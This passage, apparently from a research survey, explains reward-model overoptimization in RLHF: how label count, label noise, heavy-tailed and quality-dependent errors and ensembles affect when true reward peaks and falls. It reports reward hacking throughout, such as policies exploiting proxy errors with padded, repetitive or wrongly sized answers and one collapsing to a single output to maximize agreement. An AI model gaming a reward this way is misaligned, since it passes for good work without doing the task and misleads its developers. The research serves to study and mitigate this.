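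They also designed a more cautious way of choosing among the sampled answers, which accounts for the reward model's uncertainty, and proved that its performance does not get worse as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the cautious method did not fall. But caution cannot make up for a poor reward model. The researchers also proved that, for any selection method, there are cases in which the loss is at least a quarter of √(C × error), where the error is the average squared error and C is larger when the starting policy rarely gives the best answers. Better labels can reduce this loss by reducing the error.

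Even an ideal reward model can lead to worse results than no optimization if the starting point is unusually good. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an uninformative reward model does no harm, because an arbitrary relevant answer is worth as much as the starting policy's answer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied a closely related model without this assumption. They assume instead that most outcomes a highly capable agent could bring about are nearly worthless, while a policy that knows nothing leaves the world roughly as it is. In one of their examples, a robot with random controls falls over, but a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world.

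They calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a perfect optimizer to stay above a safety threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and an agent could bring about any particular outcome with a probability of at most one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so a developer with fewer than 2.3 million labels would end up below the threshold after full optimization, however accurate the labels were. Limited optimization can still help, because for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and strength of optimization beat the starting policy. In this model, the true reward can therefore rise to a peak and then fall below its starting level, and preventing the fall can take millions of labels.

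Best-of-n sampling is closer to the safer model because it only chooses among answers sampled from the starting policy, while reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never give.

### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a design like that of Gao and colleagues, but with newer models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

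A Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot comparison site. The team split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, and the gold model labelled all 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs and tested them on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n up to 8,192.

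They fitted four curves to these peak heights, each with two adjustable constants. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies with error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) had an R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The returns on labels diminish much faster than a square root would imply.

The team repeated the test with tilting, which reweights the 8,192 answers using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. They also repeated it with noisy labels, drawing each at random with Bradley-Terry odds based on the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The table lists the R² of the √(log M) curve in all ten settings. The team did not run noisy labels with the largest proxy.

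| Proxy parameters | Error-free labels, best-of-n | Error-free labels, tilting | Noisy labels, best-of-n | Noisy labels, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 | – | – |

The curve keeps its shape even when a third of the labels are wrong, as the theory suggests it should. These errors were mild because, under Bradley-Terry odds, most of them fall on pairs of nearly equal answers. R² also measures only the fit to the curve's shape, and it would be just as high if noise lowered every peak by the same proportion. The R² values therefore do not measure how much the errors reduced gold reward.

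It is unclear whether √(log M) or log M describes the data better. For the smallest proxies, statistical tests found no significant difference, and with noisy labels the log M curve fitted slightly better. The tests did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, if they are matched at 600 and 300,000 labels, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between those points. The choice matters more for forecasts. If a developer went from 300,000 labels to 300 million, the total rise since 600 labels would be 2.1 times its measured size under log M and 1.8 times under √(log M).

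More labels also meant more prompts and more training updates. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. The team trained each proxy in a single pass with 600 comparisons per update, so the number of updates ranged from one to 500. Gao and colleagues separated the effect of new data from that of extra updates and found that only new data mattered, but nobody has repeated their check in this experiment.

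### Labels that carry over to other answers

The good fit can obscure a difference between the theorem and the experiment. In the theorem, a label gives information only about the two answers it compares, and an unlabelled answer is worth μ on average. In the experiment, the proxies scored new answers to new prompts, so all of the measured gain came from generalization, which the theorem represents only through p. The theory suggested the √(log M) curve, but the proof does not explain why neural networks follow it.

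The benefit of more labels can be very different if labels carry over to other answers in a regular way. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study DPO with a fixed KL penalty, assuming that a fixed number of parameters determines the reward of every answer and that the policy can represent the best solution. The gap between the trained policy and the best policy for that penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of labels, so a thousandfold increase in labels removes about 99.9% of it. They also prove that no method can shrink the gap at a faster rate.

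This is consistent with the logarithmic law, which describes how the highest attainable gain grows, whereas Han and colleagues describe how quickly a developer approaches the best result for a given penalty. More labels cannot take the policy past that result. Their upper bound applies only above a minimum number of labels, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The smallest proxy in the 70-billion-parameter experiment had 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest dataset had labels, so a developer with a large neural network may never have enough labels for the faster rate to apply.

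In the analysis by Han and colleagues, the gap at a given M also depends on which pairs the annotators see. Labels reduce it most when they cover the differences between answers that matter to the final policy. In a simulated test, drawing pairs mainly from the starting policy's most frequent answers gave poor results that hardly improved with more labels, while choosing pairs with the researchers' formula worked much better. The formula also helped with real language models. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about half of a dataset of 160,800 human comparisons, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers more often when the formula had chosen the comparisons than when the choice was arbitrary.

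### Where the measured peaks lie

The theory predicts that the peak's height grows as √(log M) and that the useful KL budget grows as log M. Aouad and colleagues tested the first prediction, but they did not fit a curve to the amount of optimization at which each peak occurred, so only the proof supports the second.

Their measurements also stop at n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. If a proxy's gold reward was still rising at that point, its true peak is later and higher than the one recorded. The theory allows this for the larger datasets, since with 300,000 labels and p = 1 the useful budget could be between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. A cut-off at 8 nats would lower the highest recorded peaks and make the curve flatten sooner, which would favour √(log M) over log M. The two larger proxies are the most likely to be affected, because Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models peak later. These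 are also the proxies for which the tests favoured √(log M).

The rewards in the experiment were not normally distributed either. For the four prompts the team examined, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, so searching for an exceptional answer could gain less than it does in the model. The upper limit still holds, because its proof only needs tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The guaranteed gain may not hold, though. For instance, if an answer can only be right or wrong, the gain stops growing once the policy is always right.

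The experiment used no human labels, and neither the experiment nor the model includes systematic label error. If the labels had such errors, the formula would describe the gain in what the labellers prefer.

The team also did not train a policy. PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so gold reward under PPO could peak well after log(1 + 2pM) nats, even if the height of the peak has the same limit. A developer who used the formula to decide when to stop a PPO run might stop too early.

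## Mathematical models of label error

Some errors in a reward model make true reward rise less than the proxy score suggests, but further optimization never lowers it. Other errors cause true reward to rise and then fall. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are and whether they tend to occur on good answers or poor ones.

### Independent noise

The simplest case has a proxy score equal to the true reward X plus noise Z, where Z is independent of X. Gao and colleagues show that if both are normally distributed, the average true reward of answers with proxy score x is

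E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Expected true reward rises linearly with the proxy score x. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the slope is 0.5, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, and the rest is noise. Cutting the noise variance to a quarter of that raises the slope to 0.8. Cleaner labels can therefore make true reward rise faster, but they can't delay its peak because it has no peak in this model.

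Noise still reduces the gain from best-of-1,000 sampling, which is 3.24 standard deviations of true reward without noise. The gain falls to about 2.29 if the noise variance equals the variance of the true reward, and to about 2.90 if the noise variance is a quarter as large.

This loss is called regressional Goodhart, a term from a 2018 classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Similarly, the top scorers on one exam usually do well on a second, but not quite as well, because some of them were lucky the first time.

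The formula also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range. Gold reward did fall in the 2022 experiments, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either their noise broke these assumptions or some other effect was involved.

### Errors outside the training data

They think the main cause of the fall was extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between proxy and true reward breaks down for unusual answers. For instance, a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores keeps doing so after extra length stops helping.

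Gao and colleagues use the two effects to interpret the constants in their gold-curve formulas. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they treat the gap between the proxy score's slope and α as the regressional loss. They attribute β mostly to extremal failures. On this reading, β fell with reward model size because larger models failed less badly on unfamiliar answers.

This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The team estimated both constants from the same curves and did not measure noise and out-of-distribution errors separately.

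The other two categories in the 2018 classification are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, a feature such as length correlates with quality without causing it, so selecting for length does not improve answers. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy.

### Light and heavy tails

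Even independent errors can produce a peak if a few of them are extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Normal distributions have light tails. Financial returns are a common example of heavy tails.

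Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty gives little protection when the proxy score has a heavy tail:

1. Suppose that the starting policy has an average proxy score of 0, and let P(t) be its chance of giving an answer that scores above t.
2. Build a new policy that gives such answers with probability c/t, for some constant c. Leave the relative frequencies of answers on each side of the threshold unchanged.
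3. The high-scoring answers add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average score. The other answers still average about 0 when t is large, so the new policy's average score is at least about c.
4. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(t)).
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. The KL divergence therefore shrinks towards zero as t grows, while the average proxy score stays near c or above it.

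For example, let P(t) be 1/t³ and let c be 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives a high-scoring answer 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot rise much when the KL divergence is tiny. A policy can therefore have an enormous proxy score and a true reward no higher than it started with, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and think it more likely that KL divergence and proxy score would both grow during training.

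They then consider a different kind of optimization, which accepts only answers whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. Here they assume that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of accepted answers eventually returns to its starting value, because an extreme score almost always comes from a huge error rather than a high true reward. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

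Overoptimization also depends on the optimization method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n policies avoid the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad family of reward distributions, including some with heavy tails. For these distributions, the expected proxy score grows no faster than a power of log n, because best-of-n can only choose an extreme answer if it has sampled one.

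### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked approximately normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

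Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the team also searched for them with a method designed to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. The best sequence was so unlikely under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

These results suggest light tails but do not establish them. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the two reward models are small by current standards. A light-tailed score also does not guarantee a light-tailed error, although Kwa and colleagues think exceptions are unusual.

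### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, the theory predicts that true reward will not fall, yet Gao and colleagues observed that it did. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption is wrong because policies that exploit large errors may also activate features that make the answers worse.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. True reward has a standard normal distribution. If it lies between −1 and 1, the proxy adds normal noise with a variance of 4. Otherwise the proxy is exact. High scores then go disproportionately to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Accepting only answers that score above 1 gives an average true reward of about 0.74, while accepting only those above 3.5 gives about 0.31. Kwa and colleagues state that the average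 tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but the calculation gives a limit of 1, because mediocre answers with true reward near 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold. The example still supports their point, because the average does not grow without limit, as it would if the errors were independent of true reward.

Simple correlation between error and true reward is not enough to cause a reversal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which the two are jointly normal. The slope of the line becomes

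(Var(X) + Cov(X,Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2Cov(X,Z))

If true reward varies more than the error, the slope is always positive and optimization keeps increasing true reward. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with true reward, the slope can be negative, and optimization reduces true reward from the start. True reward does not rise and then fall in either case.

When label errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the true reward, optimization can push the average true reward below its starting level. In another example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors fall mostly on answers with low true reward, and optimization drives the average true reward to its minimum.

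### Correct and incorrect answers in best-of-n

Problems with checkable answers can be used to see whether errors depend on quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the fact that best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one.

If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). The mean is fixed, but the second term grows with m. Correct answers can therefore score higher on average and still be outscored at large n if the incorrect answers' scores are more spread out.

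| Higher average score | Greater spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Keeps rising towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Keeps falling towards 0% |

In the second case, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

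n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for incorrect. This is an estimate of where the two highest scores cross, and the accuracy peak may lie somewhat before or after it.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and an answer-writing model. They report averages for each reward model on three combinations of dataset and answer-writing model, giving 18 settings. Correct answers had higher average scores in all 18, and incorrect answers had greater score variance in 16. Both were true for 71% of individual problems, so an eventual fall may be common.

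It may also come too late to matter. For one of the six, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the published averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to school mathematics problems give an n* of about 120. For Pythia-12B's answers to harder mathematics problems, the two spreads are nearly equal and n* is extremely large. These figures are rough because they rely on averages over problems that differ widely.

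With the same reward model, drawing more samples raised accuracy over the whole dataset from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. But on the subset where the team identified reward hacking, accuracy stayed near 16% up to 512 samples and then fell to 4.9%.

The team also devised a stopping rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling at the estimated n*. On the problems with reward hacking, the rule raised accuracy at the largest budget from 4.9% to 8.6%. Accuracy over the whole dataset hardly changed, and the rule used about 28% fewer samples.

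Yano and colleagues' analysis suggests why a reward model's accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to its peak, although they did not vary the labels. Going from one sample to two helps if a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one, which is what comparison accuracy measures. But with many samples, only the very highest scores matter. Better labels would delay the fall after the peak if they reduced the spread of scores among incorrect answers.

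The overall distribution of scores is also not enough to predict overoptimization. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) emphasizes that rare, extreme proxy scores can dominate selection and trigger reward hacking. Yano and colleagues add that even a heavy tail is harmless in best-of-n if most of the extreme scores belong to correct answers. Their analysis covers only problems with verifiable answers and leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

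### A toy model of three sources of error

The following toy model uses invented numbers and combines label errors, a limited number of labels and the limits of the reward model itself.

Each answer has a quality q and a style s, which could be how confident it sounds. Among the starting policy's answers, these are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is

q − c(s² − 1)

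People therefore prefer a moderate style, and c sets how much they dislike extremes in either direction. The reward model scores each answer as q + ws, where any nonzero w is an error. Confident starting answers are no better on average than hesitant ones, so a reward model of this form would learn w = 0 from unlimited perfect labels.

Optimizing with strength t means multiplying each answer's probability by e^(t(q + ws)) and rescaling, which is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/t. This shifts the average quality from 0 to t and the average style from 0 to tw, and leaves their variances unchanged. The average true reward is then

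t − ct²w²

The first term is the gain in quality, and the second is the damage from an increasingly extreme style. True reward peaks at t = 1/(2cw²), where it equals 1/(4cw²).

The KL divergence is t²(1 + w²)/2. If d is its square root, the true reward is d(α − βd), with α = √(2/(1 + w²)) and β = 2cw²/(1 + w²). This is the same form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. A larger w lowers α, because more of the movement goes into style instead of quality, and it also raises β. A single mistake in the reward model can affect both constants, so α and β need not correspond to separate kinds of error.

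Now suppose that w varies from one trained reward model to another, and that the average of w² is

b² + v/M + a²

Here b is the labellers' systematic preference for confident answers, M is the number of labels, v measures the random variation in each label, and a represents mistakes the reward model would make even with unlimited perfect labels.

More labels shrink only the middle term. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to illustrate how a reward model learns directional errors. If a bias raises the chance that labellers prefer one of two equally good answers from 50% to 60%, a reward model that fits the labels exactly scores that answer about 0.41 points higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that, with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it, the direction of the labellers' bias determines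 whether optimization makes answers that endorse the user's stated view more or less common.

The table gives the peak for c = 1 and v = 250.

| Labels (M) | Systematic error (b) | Reward model error (a²) | Average w² | Peak location (t) | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3125 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 8 | 4 |
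| Unlimited | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, systematic error and the shortage of labels contribute equally to w². Unlimited labels move the peak from 1 to 2, and halving the systematic error moves it to 1.6. Doing both moves it to 8, because each change reduces the error that limits the benefit of the other.

The value of extra labels therefore depends on their quality. With b = 0.5, going from 1,000 to 4,000 labels moves the peak to 1.6, as halving b would. Going from 4,000 to 100,000 moves it only to 1.98, and no number of labels can take it past 2.

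In the last row, the labels are perfect and unlimited, but the reward model still has its own error, so there is still a peak, at 5. In this mathematical model, better labels delay overoptimization but cannot prevent it unless the reward model's own error is also zero.

### What the toy model assumes

The peak exists because the reward model cannot represent the true reward: its score is a linear function of style, while people's preferences follow a curve. A more flexible reward model could learn the curve from labels, but the labels would need to cover enough answers with extreme styles, which the starting policy rarely produces.

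The formula for the average of w² assumes that the three errors are unrelated. If the reward model's mistakes also tended to favour confident answers, they would add to the labellers' bias, and the peak would come earlier. The table gives the peaks of the average curve over many reward models. An individual reward model with an unusually small w would peak later.

In this model, labels affect only the weight on style, and the weight on quality is always 1. Real labelling errors would also distort how the reward model scores quality. Real answers have many features besides style, and the damage from each would add up, so small errors on many features could matter as much as one large error.

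Every label also improves the scoring of all answers, because the toy model has only one unknown weight. If b and a were both zero, the height of the peak would grow in proportion to M, much faster than in the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues. The toy model therefore overstates the benefit of additional labels wherever they carry over poorly to new answers.

Finally, w stays fixed throughout optimization, as it would if developers collected all their labels before training the policy.

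## Experiments that add random errors to the labels

In theory, adding random errors to labels is like having fewer labels. If errors reverse a fraction e of the labels, then under the Bradley-Terry model each label carries at most (1 − 2e)² as much information as a correct one. That is 64% when 10% of labels are wrong, 25% when 25% are wrong, and 9% when 35% are wrong. Since smaller datasets lead to a lower gold reward and more overoptimization, noisy labels should too. Several experiments have added errors deliberately, but most measured only final performance, not how the gold reward changed as optimization increased.

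### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the 2022 scaling experiments with open models and added label noise. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model chose the better one. They reversed 25% of these labels, or 35% in a supplementary experiment, and kept an error-free version for comparison. They then optimized against the proxies using best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats) and 3,000 steps of PPO.

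They chose 25% because human labellers typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons. But two labellers can disagree more often than either one errs. If each errs independently at rate e, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of pairs. An error rate of 25% gives 62.5% agreement, near the bottom of the human range, and 35% gives 54.5%, below that range. Agreement of 75% requires an error rate of about 15%. People also disagree most about close pairs, whereas random flips reverse easy pairs as often as close ones, unlike the noise that Aouad and colleagues used.

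The clearest evidence that noise affects the peak is in an appendix, where Coste and colleagues reproduced the 2022 best-of-n curves. They used noisy labels because overoptimization was hard to see without them at the values of n they had enough compute to test. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. The average gold reward peaked and fell before 8.4 nats with noisy labels, but had no obvious peak in that range with clean ones. This suggests that noise brings the peak forward, though a steeper fall after the peak would also make overoptimization easier to see. The size of the change is uncertain because the appendix plots the curves but does not list the location or height of each peak.

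Individual reward models also differ in ways the average does not show. The team trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same clean labels, changing only the random seed. Some overoptimized, but the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not. This is further evidence against the guess by Gao and colleagues that held-out loss predicts robustness, although the differences in loss were small.

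### Combining reward models trained on the same labels

Coste and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an ensemble, a group of reward models used together, could withstand more optimization. They trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- Mean optimization takes the average score.
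- Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance among the scores.

Suppose the five proxies score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.5. Mean optimization prefers the first answer, 2 to 1.5, because of a single outlier. Worst-case optimization prefers the second, 1.5 to 1. So does uncertainty-weighted optimization, 1.5 to 0 if the multiple is 0.5.

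The table shows what happened to the gold reward in best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies.

| Score used for selection | Clean labels | 25% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy | Fall hard to detect on average | Peak, then fall |
| Mean of five | No fall | Peak, then fall |
| Worst case of five | No fall | No fall |
| Uncertainty-weighted | No fall | No fall |

Averaging was enough with clean labels, but with noisy labels only the two conservative methods prevented a fall. The variance among the five scores during PPO may explain the difference. Under mean optimization with clean labels, it started small and nearly tripled. With noisy labels, it started much higher, and it grew about 2.5 times because the policy could still exploit answers that only some proxies overrated. Under uncertainty-weighted optimization with noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%.

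At n = 12,500, an ensemble's final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Part of the 75% comes from the single proxy's decline after its peak, which a developer could have avoided by stopping earlier. Percentage gains also depend on where the reward scale has its zero. On individual prompts, the ensemble's uncertainty-weighted choice beat the single proxy's choice almost as often with clean labels (57.2%) as with noisy ones (58.2%).

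Even so, with the same noisy labels, the gold reward fell within 8.4 nats under a single proxy but did not fall under the conservative methods. The location of the peak therefore depends on both the labels and how a developer uses them.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the conservative methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it while reducing the gold reward very little, and with 25% noise the gold reward remained stable when the team extended training to 10,000 steps. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. The single-proxy policies also showed familiar symptoms of overoptimization. For example, when the team asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy gave a long answer that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The ensembles helped by a similar amount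 with 35% noise.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) instead changed the design of a single reward model so that it builds each score from a small set of non-negative features. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 40,000 comparisons with label error rates of 10% to 40%. At 40%, their design improved accuracy by up to 16.7% over a standard reward model and did about as well as a standard model trained with 10–20% errors. The experiment measured the reward models' accuracy, so it does not show how the errors affected the gold peak.

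### Errors that all the reward models share

An ensemble can only correct errors its members disagree on. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this with human labels. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, writing helpful replies, and writing summaries consistent with their sources. This gave 25 reward models of each size per task.

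Reward models of the same size, trained for the same task, had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when picking the best of 16 summaries or helpful replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement. Reward models trained on the same labels can therefore give very different scores to the answers that optimization favours.

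Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single models, and they worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs. Coste and colleagues' five proxies shared one pretrained model, so they were probably less diverse than they could have been. Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for methods that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including multiple scoring layers on one shared network and averaging the parameters of separately trained reward models.

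None of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the members of an ensemble rewarded these flaws, so combining their scores did not prevent them. A systematic label error would probably cause the same problem, since every member learns from the same labels.

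Eisenstein and colleagues did not vary label accuracy, and they sampled at most 64 answers in best-of-n, or about 3.2 nats. Their results therefore show a limit of ensembles but not the effect of label noise on the peak.

### Noise in a reward that nobody has to learn

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model and checks each answer, for example by running code or comparing a number with an answer key. Two 2026 studies added errors to these checks and found that training can tolerate a lot of noise.

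Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests, and flipped some of the test results. They evaluated the policies on 90 other problems with correct tests. In their main experiment, each flip reversed the results for a whole group of answers to the same problem. Without noise, Qwen3 8B, an open model, scored 0.890 late in training. Its score was within one percentage point of that with up to 20% noise, two points lower with 30%, and substantially lower with 40%. The differences at low noise are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

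Their training algorithm, GRPO, rewards each answer according to how it compares with others in its group, so reversing every result in a group exactly reverses the update. If this happens with probability p, the average update (ignoring some details of the algorithm) is 1 − 2p times its usual size, which is 60% at p = 0.2 and 40% at p = 0.3. The policy still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. Errors that affected answers in the same group differently were more harmful, as seen in the scores for Qwen3 8B at a 10% error rate.

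| What each flip reverses | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct tests) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group of answers | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test's results for a group | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| One test's result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Noisy tests did not clearly make performance peak earlier. The best score came after an average of 209 steps with correct tests and 209 to 249 steps with noisy ones, and the timing varied a lot between runs. True performance can also fall with correct tests, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B, which peaked at 0.658 and finished at 0.505.

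These results may not carry over to reward models. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a policy had no fixed mistake to exploit. Training a reward model on noisy labels can leave lasting mistakes in its scores, which every later optimization step can exploit. Repeated errors may be more harmful than fresh ones even without a learned reward. When a 4-billion-parameter model's predictions replaced the actual test results, the best score was only 0.704, though this was a single run and the model differed from the random noise in more than one way.

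Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used fixed errors in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* For a chosen share of training problems, they replaced the correct answer in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse once the share of wrong answers reached 50%. With 30% or less, most combinations of model and subject performed about as well as with a correct key.

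These wrong answers were the model's own most common mistakes, not random errors. The tolerance also depended on the policy, and Rahman and colleagues attribute it to the models' earlier training. After they gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more mathematical text and supervised training on worked solutions, it improved even when 70% of the answer key was corrupted. They report performance over training steps, not KL divergence, so the results give little evidence of where a gold peak would occur.

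They found a clearer rise and fall when they replaced the answer key with a reward for matching the majority of the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output to maximize agreement. Unlike a fixed key, even a mostly wrong one, the majority answer changes with the policy, so the policy can raise its reward by making its answers agree.

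### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did. This is an apparent counterexample to the idea that better reward models produce better policies.

They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions, using 3,853 training questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the accuracy of the reward models by training them for different numbers of steps, from 2 to 5,730, and did not vary the quality of the labels. A reward model that has barely started training may make quite different mistakes from one fully trained on noisy labels.

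The most accurate reward models classified 69% of test cases correctly for relevance, 77% for factuality and 70% for completeness. The team graded the final policies with three other reward models, which had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These graders were hardly better than the best reward models in the experiment, and their errors could have changed the ranking of the policies.

Chen and colleagues also did not hold the amount of optimization equal. They stopped training whenever the KL divergence exceeded a threshold, but the policies could still differ in KL divergence below it. The best-performing reward model led to a lower KL divergence than the most accurate one on relevance, and a higher one on factuality and completeness. The paper has no curve of quality against KL divergence that would let readers compare the policies at equal divergence.

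The selection method may also have favoured moderately accurate reward models. They tested many reward models at regular intervals and picked the best results. Each task had only one most accurate reward model but many less accurate ones, so if the results were noisy, a less accurate model was likely to come first by chance. The published settings list a single random seed.

The paradox could still reflect a real effect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three papers that found that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models. Its proposed explanation is that accuracy does not measure the gaps between scores. The paper proves that optimization can be extremely slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all of a policy's answers, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

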